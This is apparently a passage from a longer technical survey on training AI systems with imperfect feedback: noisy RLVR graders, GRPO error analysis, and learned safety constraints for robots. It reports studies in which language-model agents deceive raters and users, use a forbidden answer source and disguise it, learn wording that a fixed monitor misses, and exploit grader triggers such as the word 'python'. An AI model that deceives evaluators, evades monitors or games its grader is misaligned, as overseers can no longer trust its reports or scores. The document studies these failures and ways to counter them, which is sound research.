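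Their theory doesn't need an exact list of the rater's features. A broader model is enough if it can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from a large neural network's internal representations, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't try this.

Letting raters see more may be more practical. Emmons suggests tools for inspecting what an agent did on a computer, though these take money to build and time to use. Lang and colleagues mention combining many cheap ratings based on partial views with a few expensive ones based on full views.

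### Tests with language models

The theory assumes that the rater's observations depend only on the state of the environment. Many language-model agents also write the reports people use to judge them, which gives them another way to influence the rating. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) defines deception as a final report that gives an impression of success inconsistent with what the agent did. *DecepEval* (2026) compares agents with and without an incentive to look successful. In one pair of runs, new facts meant that the agent should stop relying on a source and send the case for review. One run offered an immediate reward for keeping the original decision. In the run without that incentive, the agent's final instruction reflected the new status.

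Those comparisons show how incentives affect agents that are already trained. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studies training itself, with people who had limited time to check answers and programs. Training on an imperfect reward taught models to persuade these people even when the models were wrong. As a control, the researchers trained on the true reward and had people judge 160 questions. Correctness increased, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and wrongly approved answers increased much less than under the imperfect reward. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. On question answering, the control model's explanations were often so unconvincing that people marked themselves unsure. Training on people's approval would have rewarded better explanations, which is the useful side of the incentive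 behind overjustification.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, measured how far training can change an agent's behavior when only the outcome counts. In one task, three small language models answered questions by searching and could consult a forbidden source that held the correct answers. In another, they played professionals with a hidden misdeed or mistake that a user then asked about. The researchers first trained the models on outcomes alone, then continued training with a second model, the monitor, which read the whole record and quoted evidence of deception. The agent lost reward when a fixed verifier confirmed the monitor's accusation. The monitor kept learning alongside the agent.

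| Measure | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the forbidden source, before training | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| After training on outcomes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| After training with the monitor | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deceived the user in role-play, before training | 88.3% | 80.9% | 69.0% |
| After training on outcomes | 93.4% | 76.7% | 30.9% |
| After training with the monitor | 6.3% | 9.4% | 7.2% |

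The effect in the search task is about as large as it can be, but most of it was rule-breaking without a cover story. After training on outcomes, the models passed off the forbidden material as ordinary search results in only 5% to 15% of cases. The paper's text describes deception rising to nearly 100% on every task, but in the role-play task it rose slightly for Gemma and fell for both Qwen models, by more than half for the larger one. Hiding conduct from the evaluator therefore doesn't make deception inevitable, but training reinforces deception when it raises the score. The forbidden source could raise scores a lot because it held the correct answers, and the untrained models answered only 16% to 33% of questions correctly without it.

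A fixed monitor, which flagged deception but didn't learn, was much less reliable. Use of the forbidden source stayed at 100% for Gemma and 99.7% for the smaller Qwen model, and fell to 37% for the larger one. Li and colleagues found that agents with a fixed monitor first deceived less, then learned wording that the monitor missed. For an agent with 8 billion parameters, an adaptive monitor with 3 billion worked as well as one with 8 billion.

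The verifier mattered as much as the monitor. When the researchers removed a simple check that the quoted evidence appeared in the record, the verifier accepted about half of all false accusations, and the agent went back to using the forbidden source on 99.9% of questions. An agent gains little by avoiding the source if it is often punished anyway. The method also depends on a complete record of what the agent did, which the rater of the CUDA installation did not have.

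## A language model trained against a grader that makes mistakes

Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mainly for mathematics and programming. An automatic grader compares the model's mathematical answer with an answer key, or runs its code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

This grader has access to the whole answer, unlike the person who rated the CUDA installation from a log, but it can still be wrong. A checker that compares text may reject 0.5 when the answer key lists 1/2, and a short set of tests may pass a program with a bug. Gupta and Joshi found that rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while test suites and language models used as graders mostly err by accepting wrong ones.

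### Grading answers in groups

GRPO, the standard algorithm for this kind of training, has the model write a group of answers to the same question. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

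If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing answer has −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

### Why the sign of J sets the direction of learning

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct answers that it rejects. They combine into a single number, known in statistics as Youden's index:

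J = 1 − FPR − FNR

J is the factor by which a grader's random errors multiply the gap between the average rewards for right and wrong answers. A grader that flips a coin to score each answer has J = 0.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how GRPO trains a model when the grader's errors are random. In the simplest version of their analysis, the model answers a question wrongly with probability p, which is a logistic function of a single parameter z.

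1. The gap between the average rewards is J. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, so the gap between the average advantages is J/σ.
2. The update changes z in proportion to the average of each answer's advantage times the gradient of its log-probability. That gradient is 1 − p for a wrong answer and −p for a correct one. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives −p(1 − p)J/σ.
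3. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. With learning rate η, this gives

rate of change of p = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Every factor except J is positive when p is strictly between 0 and 1. Wrong answers therefore become rarer until they disappear if J is positive, and more common until no correct answers remain if J is negative. If J = 0, the share of wrong answers does not change systematically. A model that never gives a correct answer (p = 1) will continue to give only wrong ones under any grader, because it has no correct answers to reinforce.

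Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors with a positive J change how fast the model learns but not the outcome. Their rule of thumb is that J = 0.5 doubles the number of training steps. The slowdown is uneven, however, because σ also depends on the errors. With 20% false positives and 30% false negatives, the equation gives about half the normal speed when half the answers are wrong, but less than a quarter when only 5% are wrong. At that point a perfect grader's rewards hardly vary, while this grader's still do because it fails 30% of correct answers. Late in training, cutting the share of wrong answers to a hundredth multiplies the number of steps by ten with a perfect grader and by a hundred with one that rejects some correct answers.

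The conclusion also depends on training without a KL penalty, a common addition that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. With the penalty, training settles where the pull of the reward balances the penalty's pull back towards the original model. A smaller J weakens only the reward's pull, so the model settles at a lower accuracy, and longer training doesn't raise it.

To test the theory, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 Python problems. They graded each program with unit tests, then randomly flipped the verdicts at fixed rates. The table shows the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on its first attempt after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

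| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matched the sign of J in every row. The experiment doesn't show that the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one, because all of them stopped after two passes through the data.

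Of the two graders with J = 0.3, the one with only false negatives did slightly better. Rad and colleagues link this to their result about late training, but that result would favor the other grader, since false negatives slow the last stage. The early stage fits the difference better, because when most answers are wrong, a grader that makes only false negatives passes very few of them, so σ is small and the equation predicts faster learning for the same J.

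### Correcting for known error rates

If the designer knows both error rates, they can replace the grader's rewards with values that are right on average. A pass becomes (1 − FPR)/J and a fail becomes −FPR/J. With 20% false positives and 30% false negatives, J is 0.5, so the rewards 1 and 0 become 1.6 and −0.4. The averages are then

- for a correct answer: 0.7 × 1.6 + 0.3 × (−0.4) = 1
- for a wrong answer: 0.2 × 1.6 + 0.8 × (−0.4) = 0

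The drawback is extra variance. The two rewards are now 2 apart instead of 1, which quadruples the variance of an answer's reward. As J approaches zero, this variance grows without limit.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, point out that this correction has no effect on ordinary GRPO. The correction only shifts and stretches the rewards, and GRPO removes both changes when it subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. They therefore also replace that standard deviation with an estimate of what it would have been if the grader had made no errors. The alternative is Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the average but doesn't divide.

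The correction was tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by flipping correct verdicts at known rates. These results are for Dr. GRPO with 20% false positives and 30% false negatives.

| Model | No errors | Errors, uncorrected | Errors, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74.3% | 65.9% | 70.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65.7% | 53.0% | 68.5% |

The correction recovered about half of the loss for the Qwen model. The Llama model scored above its error-free score, which El Mansouri and colleagues suggest may be a regularising effect. Another possible reason is that, in Dr. GRPO, correcting with one pair of error rates divides every advantage by J. At J = 0.5, this doubles the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty, which a designer could also do by changing the settings, without knowing the error rates.

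A test with ordinary GRPO supports fixing the divisor as well as the rewards. When the grader gave 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, accuracy was 75.7% without correction, 75.4% with only the rewards corrected, and 77.9% with the new divisor as well. With an error-free grader, accuracy was 78.4%.

The researchers also used existing reward models as graders and estimated their error rates from about 1,500 examples. The largest gain was 6.7 percentage points, from 52.5% to 59.2%, for the Llama model and a grader with 2% false positives and 39% false negatives. On programming problems, with a grader that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 points and 0.1 points. The researchers created the wrong answers for the estimates by altering correct ones, for instance by changing numbers or adding bugs. These might be easier or harder for a grader to catch than the mistakes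 a model makes in training, which change as the model learns.

### Earlier work on perturbed rewards

The correction is older than RLVR. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, introduced it for agents with unreliable reward sensors, building on a 2013 method for training classifiers on mislabelled data. They call the corrected values surrogate rewards. For more than two reward levels, they describe the errors with a confusion matrix **C**, whose entry in row j and column k is the probability that the sensor shows reward k when the true reward is j. If **R** lists the true reward levels, the surrogates are

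**R̂** = **C**⁻¹**R**

Q-learning with these surrogates provably converges to the optimal values. The bound on the amount of data needed grows by a factor of 1/det(**C**)². With two reward levels, the determinant is J, so J = 0.5 raises the bound fourfold. This matches the earlier calculation for noisy rewards, where halving the gap between two actions quadrupled the number of trials. On five Atari games, the surrogates raised PPO's average score by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%.

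Their result doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards, because they assume that the errors follow fixed probabilities that the agent can estimate. When the true reward for each state and action is fixed, their program estimates the matrix of these probabilities by comparing repeated observations of the same reward. This works only if the errors vary between observations. If a sensor is wrong in the same way every time, its observations all agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

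*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the confusion matrix to continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals. The paper notes that errors in the observed reward can change which policy looks best. For example, if a sensor shows a true reward of 10 as 0 in 60% of cases, the observed reward averages 4 and looks worse than a reward of 5 that is always shown correctly.

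### Errors the model can learn to trigger

All these methods assume that an answer's chance of being misgraded depends only on whether it is correct. Egashira and colleagues tested what happens when that chance also depends on how the model writes the answer. They used sums of three to six terms, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because they could always compute the true reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 new questions per step. With a correct grader, both models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

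The researchers then added one type of error at a time:

- Random errors flipped 20% or 50% of the verdicts on either wrong or correct answers.
- Systematic false negatives rejected correct answers that used a common marker for displayed formulas, or those that didn't use it. An extreme version rejected every answer in English.
- Systematic false positives accepted wrong answers that were numerically close to the true one, or any answer that contained a chosen word.

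Some language models used as graders accept a wrong answer because of a short piece of irrelevant text. The chosen words imitate this weakness. The table shows the share of correct answers on 500 new questions after training.

| Grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
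| Rejects answers with the formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues distinguish three ways in which errors can affect training.

A delay means that the model learns more slowly but reaches a similar level. Random errors caused delays, although OLMo was still well behind after 500 steps when the grader rejected half its correct answers. Systematic false negatives also caused delays, since the model could stop using the format that the grader rejected. Even the grader that rejected English, which started with a false negative rate near 100%, only delayed training. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

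In a plateau, the true score rises and then levels off too low. When the grader accepted approximate answers, its false positive rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer in a group then had the same reward, so the advantages were zero and learning stalled while the model was still far from perfect. Rewarding the word "Certainly" had a similar effect. The model began otherwise normal solutions with it and earned full reward whether or not the sum was right.

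In a collapse, the true score falls, sometimes to almost nothing. The models trained with "python" replaced the normal solution with something that looked like a Python program, followed by an invented output, and gave that number as the answer.

J alone doesn't explain the collapse. A grader that makes only false positives has an FNR of zero, so J = 1 − FPR can't be negative. According to Rad and colleagues' equation, such a grader can slow or stop learning but never reverse it. The equation applies the same false-positive rate to all wrong answers, though, and here some of them are certain to pass.

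Suppose a model writes ten answers, of which one is correct, two are wrong but contain the trigger, and seven are wrong and don't contain it. The false positive rate is 2/9, or 22%, and J is 0.78. The correct answer and the two wrong answers with the trigger each get an advantage of +1.53, so two thirds of the positive reinforcement goes to wrong answers. The trigger also works on every question, including those the model can't solve yet, so the model can learn it faster than arithmetic.

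### Why the initial error rate does not predict the outcome

Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference between "Certainly" and "python" to the behaviour that comes with each word. They define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage, computed with the correct grader, of the answers that contain it. A positive value means these answers are correct more often than the others in their group.

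They trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different short phrase as the trigger. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of answers before training. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
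| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The phrases "to the result" and "reason step by" were about equally common at the start, but rewarding the first led to a plateau and rewarding the second led to a collapse. "To the result" usually occurs in a worked solution, so rewarding it still encourages the model to work through the problem. When "reason step by" was rewarded, the model learned to repeat the instructions and never gave an answer.

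"Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage as "reason step by" but was less common and did almost no damage. The model stopped using the phrase before it could spread. "Add the first" was even rarer, but it spread because it tended to appear in correct answers, which training was reinforcing anyway.

Other tests confirm that a grader with a lower error rate can train a worse model. The researchers took the grader that accepted approximate answers and made it accept only those above the true value, or only those below it. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed, so the initial false positive rate fell, but the final scores were lower, especially for OLMo. The one-sided errors probably taught the model to overestimate or underestimate, because the accepted answers were no longer centred on the true value.

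The same grader can also affect two models differently. An instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python" during training, so the trigger had no effect on it. In another test, the grader rejected all English answers but accepted any answer with "Certainly". Qwen switched to Chinese and stopped using the word, and it was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed.

Whether the models exploited the trigger also depended on how reliably it worked. When "python" worked only half the time, neither model exploited it, and training was only slightly slower than with a correct grader. A wrong answer with the trigger then earned 0.5 on average, while a correct answer earned 1, so answering correctly again earned more.

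A designer who measures only the grader's error rate before training therefore doesn't know most of what determines the outcome: which wrong answers pass, how often the model writes them, what else it does when it writes them, and how reliably they pass. The evidence comes from one arithmetic task with artificial errors, though the main results also held with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter model.

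### "Good enough" or "destructive"?

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how much error RLVR can tolerate. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and rewarded each answer by the share of unit tests it passed. They reversed every test result for every answer in a randomly chosen fraction of groups. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the final score was within 1 percentage point of the error-free score of 0.890, and with 30% it was 2 points lower. The test set had only 90 problems, and the 95% confidence interval for the change at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

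Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems whose answer keys were the model's own wrong answers. An earlier study had used the same data and reported little harm, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of its supposedly wrong keys were correct. They removed these keys and trained on the remaining 12,769 problems. Accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than with correct keys, and no better than when they rewarded the model only for putting an answer in the required format. When only 10% of the keys were wrong, accuracy still fell by 1.5 points.

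The two studies cover different kinds of error. When Plesner and colleagues reverse every grade in a group, every advantage changes sign. If this happens with probability q, the average advantage is (1 − 2q) times the correct one, so it keeps the correct sign whenever q is below 50%. They also draw new errors each time the model attempts a problem, so a problem graded wrongly once will probably be graded correctly the next time.

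A wrong answer key causes the same error every time. The grader rejects every correct answer to that question, so the false negative rate for the question is 100%. If 40% of the model's wrong answers match the key, the false positive rate is 40% and J for that question is 1 − 0.4 − 1 = −0.4. Suppose half of all questions have keys like this and the other half have correct keys. The average J across questions is +0.3, which looks safe, but training rewards a specific mistake on half of the questions.

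*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong answer key active if the model sometimes produces the wrong answer it contains, and inactive if it never does. With an inactive key, the grader marks every answer wrong, so the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Zhu and Kang's keys were about as active as possible, since they came from the model's own answers. The average reward in training was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with correct ones, because the model could repeat its old mistakes more easily than it could find new solutions.

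Inactive keys still waste data. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with 800 problems, raising the share of inactive keys from 10% to 50% lowered average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 44.5% to 36.1%. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, using random numbers as keys left the model less accurate than it was before training. One possible reason is that a lucky match gets a lot of credit. If only one answer in a group of 16 passes, its advantage is 3.87.

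Other results in the two papers fit this explanation. Plesner and colleagues also flipped 10% of verdicts separately for each answer, which mixes false and true passes within a group. The best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they flipped whole groups at the same rate. They also used language models as graders. Training reached a best score of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller grader, the reward kept rising while the true score fell. They trained only once with each grader.

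Zhu and Kang tried a correction similar to El Mansouri and colleagues', using the true error rates, but it made little difference. One pair of rates can't describe a grader that is right about some questions and always wrong about others. Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of errors already present in a dataset for translating questions into SQL, a database language. Of 600 sampled examples, 372 had faulty answers. Training on hand-corrected versions raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points across five models.

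Both titles are therefore overstated. An imperfect grader can be good enough if its errors are random and change each time the model attempts the same problem. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two papers in much the same way. But errors from wrong answer keys and incomplete tests usually stay the same throughout training, so Zhu and Kang's results are the better guide for someone deciding whether to check their data.

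When rewards are entirely random, J is zero and the theory predicts no progress. Rad and colleagues found almost none, but Gupta and Joshi describe a 2025 experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and most of the gain disappeared on a newer test. One explanation is that GRPO's limit on the size of each update strengthens habits a model already has, and Qwen's habit of reasoning in code helped. Another is that Qwen had already been trained on the test problems, since it could complete more than half of them from the first 60% of their text. A third is that Qwen was a strong model in general. The studies used different models and settings, so the question is still open, but a rising score on an old test is weak evidence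 that the reward was informative.

### Repairing answer keys and using a correct grader part of the time

Yang and colleagues try to correct wrong keys during training. They found that early in training, accuracy rose about equally on questions with correct and wrong keys, because what the model learned from the first group carried over to the second. Their program therefore tracks the most common answer to each question. If that answer becomes more common over time and was also the most common in earlier rounds, it replaces the key. When half the keys were wrong and inactive, this method raised average accuracy from 36.1% to 44.9%. Across all noise levels tested, the average gain was 3.6 points for inactive keys and 3.9 for active ones.

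The supporting proof assumes that the model is initially more likely to give the correct answer than the one in the faulty key. When the model's most likely answer is wrong, the program could replace a correct key with that answer.

Egashira and colleagues tested using a correct grader in only some training steps. When they used it in one step out of ten, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required it in every second step. These frequencies matter because designers often accept a faulty grader when a better one is too expensive.

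In most cases, the models kept using the trigger even after their accuracy recovered. They learned to combine it with correct solutions, so the faulty grader accepted everything, and from then on the models learned only from the steps with the correct grader. Keeping the trigger is harmless if it is the word "Certainly". But if it were a harmful action, such as switching off a security check to make a test pass, a second grader that checked only the final answer would restore the score without removing the action.

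## A walking robot whose safety is judged over a stretch of time

A simulated two-legged robot called Walker2D earns reward for moving forward as fast as it can. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024) adds a safety limit that the robot's average speed over the last 50 steps must stay below a threshold. The learner has only recordings of earlier walks, each labelled safe or unsafe. It isn't given the threshold, or even the fact that the limit concerns speed.

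The reward in this task is Markov, because it depends only on the current state and action. The safety rule is not.

### Two identical states, one of them unsafe

Suppose a robot's average speed over 50 steps must not exceed 2 metres per second. Two robots are in the same pose, moving at 2.5 metres per second and about to take the same action. The first averaged 1.5 over the previous 49 steps, so its 50-step average is 1.52, which is within the limit. The second averaged 2.2, so its 50-step average is 2.21, which is over the limit. A safety cost that depends only on the current state and action must be the same for both.

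A constrained Markov decision process adds up the costs over an episode, but this doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a robot spends 100 steps at a speed of 1 and 100 steps at 2.8. If it switches speed every 25 steps, every 50-step average is 1.9. If it takes all the slow steps first, the 50-step average reaches 2.8. Any cost that depends only on the current speed has the same total for both walks, so no limit on that total can allow the first walk and rule out the second.

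A designer who knew the rule could add the last 49 speeds to the state. Some rules need much less memory. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) shows that a single bit, "safe so far", can replace the whole history when the requirement is that a system never enters an unsafe state. Low and Kumar focus on designers who can't write the rule down. They argue that a person or a program can recognise an unsafe pattern in a recording more easily than an expert can demonstrate the right behaviour or quantify the harm.

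### Splitting one label into a term for each step

Low and Kumar call a trajectory safe only if every stretch within it is safe. They train a recurrent network to predict this label. At each step t, the network reads the state sₜ, the action aₜ and its own memory hₜ, which summarises the earlier steps. It outputs a probability pₜ that the step is safe given that history, and it updates its memory. The predicted probability that the whole trajectory is safe is the product of these outputs, so its logarithm is a sum:

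log P(safe) = log p₀ + log p₁ + … + log p_T

Training adjusts the network so that P(safe) is close to 1 for trajectories labelled safe and close to 0 for the others. A single step with pₜ = 0.01 makes the whole trajectory look unsafe. Values slightly below 1 also lower P(safe) substantially over many steps, since 1,000 steps at 0.999 each give only a 37% chance of safety.

The sum turns one label into a signal for each step, much as return decomposition does for a late reward, but the label alone doesn't determine how to divide the sum. If the network gives an unsafe walk a 1% chance of being safe, the total is −4.6, which could fall entirely on the step that crossed the limit or be spread over the 50 steps before it. Low and Kumar therefore also label shorter pieces of each trajectory. If the piece that ends just before the crossing is safe, its terms must add up to almost zero, so the drop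 must come later.

### A policy that can use the memory

The learning algorithm, SafeSAC-H, extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied as well as for earning a high return. SAC trains a critic, a network that estimates the future return from each action. SafeSAC-H has two critics. Q_R estimates future reward, and Q_ψ estimates the future sum of the safety terms log pₜ. The policy learns to choose actions with a high value of

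Q_R(s, h, a) + λ · Q_ψ(s, h, a)

plus SAC's bonus for variety. The multiplier λ determines how much reward the robot should give up for safety.

The policy and both critics receive the memory h as well as the state s. The next memory depends only on the current state, memory and action, so the pair (s, h) makes the safety terms Markov, just as the pair of location and machine state did for the coffee robot. The policy can now slow down a walker that has been moving fast and let another walker in the same pose, but with a different history, keep its speed.

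Once the network is trained, the program runs it over stored trajectories and adds h and pₜ to each step. SafeSAC-H can then also learn from walks recorded before the safety model existed.

### Why the method errs towards caution

The designer wants the average of P(safe) over the policy's trajectories to be at least d, which Low and Kumar set to 0.9. But P(safe) is a product over steps, and the critics work with sums. The method therefore uses Jensen's inequality, which guarantees that

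average of P(safe) ≥ exp(average of log P(safe))

If the right-hand side is at least d, the left-hand side must be too. The program lowers λ when the average log-probability is above log d and raises λ when the average is below it. In practice, the program compares per-step averages, so the target is log d divided by the number of steps.

Suppose half the trajectories are safe with probability 1 and the other half with probability 0.8. The true average is 0.9, which meets the target, but the bound is exp(½ log 1 + ½ log 0.8) = √0.8, or about 0.894, which falls below it. The program therefore raises λ and requires slightly more safety than the designer specified.

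The difference can be much larger when the network is confident. Suppose it gives safe trajectories a probability of 1 and unsafe ones 0.001. The bound then reaches 0.9 only when at most 1.5% of trajectories are unsafe, so a nominal target of 90% becomes 98.5%. A follow-up paper, *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025), proves that the gap between the logarithms of the two sides is at most the variance of P(safe) divided by 2ε², where ε is the lowest possible value of P(safe). For the first example this limit is 0.0078, close to the actual gap of 0.0062. With ε = 0.001 the divisor is two millionths, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful.

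This caution concerns the network's predictions. If the network gives an unsafe walk a 99% chance of being safe, the bound barely reacts.

### Results on nine tasks

Low and Kumar tested the method on nine simulated tasks. In three, a robot walks or hops with a limit on the moving average of its speed. In four others, a ball or a car runs forward or in circles and may spend at most 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone. The running tasks also have a speed limit. In the eighth, the agent navigates and may spend at most one step in a dangerous zone. In the ninth, it controls the air conditioning of a server room, which must not overheat for two steps in a row.

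For each task, the researchers collected about 400,000 trajectories from an ordinary SAC agent as it learned, and a script labelled them. The trained networks classified 97% to 99% of trajectories correctly. The safety target was for 90% of trajectories to obey the true rule from start to finish. They measured this with the rule itself, so a policy could not pass by exploiting the network's mistakes.

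On the seven robot tasks, SafeSAC-H learned safe policies with good returns, averaged over ten training runs. Ordinary SAC earned more but quickly became unsafe. Two further comparisons removed one part of the method at a time:

- Without memory in the policy and critics, the agent did worse on the walker, the hopper and the circling car. It still did fairly well on most tasks. The safety terms in its training came from a network with memory, and the current state often gives some hint of what came before.
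- Without the lower bound, the program adjusted λ using the original average of P(safe). This version missed the 90% target in all seven tasks. Low and Kumar conclude that it set λ too low.

The second result supports using the bound, but it doesn't show that the bound helps because it is cautious. The bound also replaces an awkward product with a sum whose gradient is easier to estimate, and the comparison doesn't test these two differences separately.

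A script labelled every trajectory using the exact rule. At ten seconds per trajectory, a person would take about 1,100 hours to label 400,000 and would sometimes be wrong. The experiment therefore shows that a network can recover a clear rule from plentiful, correct labels, which is easier than learning what a human supervisor considers dangerous.

Training was not safe either. The classifier needs examples of unsafe walks, which came from an agent with no incentive to avoid speeding. SafeSAC-H then runs more trials before it has learned to comply. The classifier's 97–99% accuracy was also measured on trajectories from the old agent. Because the classifier stays fixed while the new policy trains, it may be less accurate on movements absent from its training data.

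### Learning from fewer labels

TraCeS keeps retraining the network as the policy changes. To choose which trajectories to have labelled, it samples predictions of each trajectory's safety and picks the trajectories whose predictions vary most relative to their average. The doctoral dissertation *From sparse feedback to sequential decision-making* (Low, 2025) places this work alongside a method for planners that already have a model of how their environment behaves and only need to learn the safety rule.

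A label in TraCeS records whether a violation has happened by a certain step. Violations are permanent, so the chance of "no violation yet" can never rise as the trajectory continues. The safety cost of a step is the drop in the natural logarithm of that chance. If the predicted chance goes from 0.98 to 0.96 and then to 0.24, the costs are 0.02 and 1.39.

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 tasks with a hidden rule that at most 25 steps in an episode may be unsafe. After training, the average number of unsafe steps was below 25 in all 12. A simpler learner, which estimated a cost for each step and a limit on the total, did so in five. PPO-Lagrangian, an established algorithm that received the true costs and the limit, did so in seven. PPO-Lagrangian is trained to keep only the average below 25, while TraCeS is trained to keep 90% of individual episodes below 25. TraCeS earned less reward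 than PPO-Lagrangian in 11 of the tasks.

The method used between 2,600 and 8,800 labelled trajectories per task, and it still met the limit in all 12 tasks when the researchers allowed only 1,000. It used more labelling than these counts suggest. They exclude an existing dataset that the researchers used to pretrain the network, although the method also met the limit in four tasks repeated without pretraining. Each trajectory also had a label every 5 or 20 steps. With a single label at the end of each episode, and 5,000 episodes, the method met the limit in only two of four tasks, and one task averaged 51 unsafe steps.

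Wrong labels did more damage in some tasks than others. The table shows the average number of unsafe steps when the researchers used 1,000 labelled trajectories and randomly flipped a share of the labels.

| Robot | No wrong labels | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
| Running ant | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
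| Running car | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

Low and colleagues describe the method as robust to moderate noise. The results for three of the four robots fit that description, but the hopper exceeded the limit by about a third when only 5% of labels were wrong.

A small test also used a human annotator, who labelled 100 trajectories per training run by whether a two-legged running robot fell within 150 steps. The trained robot stayed upright in 20 of 30 test episodes, compared with 15 for an earlier method called RLSF and 10 for the simpler learner. This is the only result here that relies on human labels, and the lead of five episodes over RLSF is small.

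The learned costs tend to peak near the step where the count of unsafe steps passes 25, which is when the label changes. But the 25 earlier unsafe steps contributed just as much to that change, so the critic has to predict the later cost at those steps. It can do this because its input includes the network's memory.

These tests are also easier than the walker's moving average in one respect. The hidden rule sums ordinary per-step costs, so a running count of unsafe steps would be enough to make it Markov.

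### When the only label is a stop signal

Many safety systems halt the machine at the first violation and give no score. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, train a policy on recordings that end this way, without further trials. They apply RUDDER to safety costs, so each step's cost is the change in a network's predicted chance that the episode will end in a stop. If the prediction rises from 0.1 to 0.7 as a car closes in on the one ahead, that step costs 0.6. As with rewards, each episode's total stays the same, so a policy that satisfies the limit under the old costs also satisfies it under the new ones.

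The violation rate fell roughly fivefold on simulated highway driving and a robot arm, each with 5,000 recorded episodes. On the highway, the reward did not differ significantly from that of an agent without a safety limit (p = 0.35), but there were only a few training runs, so the test could have missed a moderate loss. When the researchers moved the stop signal by up to 15 steps or reversed the labels of 20% of trajectories, violations rose less than with two other methods.

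Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that their network finds correlations, not causes. If drivers often brake just before a collision, the network could assign a cost to braking, much as the harm from the radium paint could be attributed to the watch-repair agent's log entry. Learning from fixed recordings makes this harder to correct, because the agent can't try braking in other situations to see what happens.

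### Inferring a limit from comparisons

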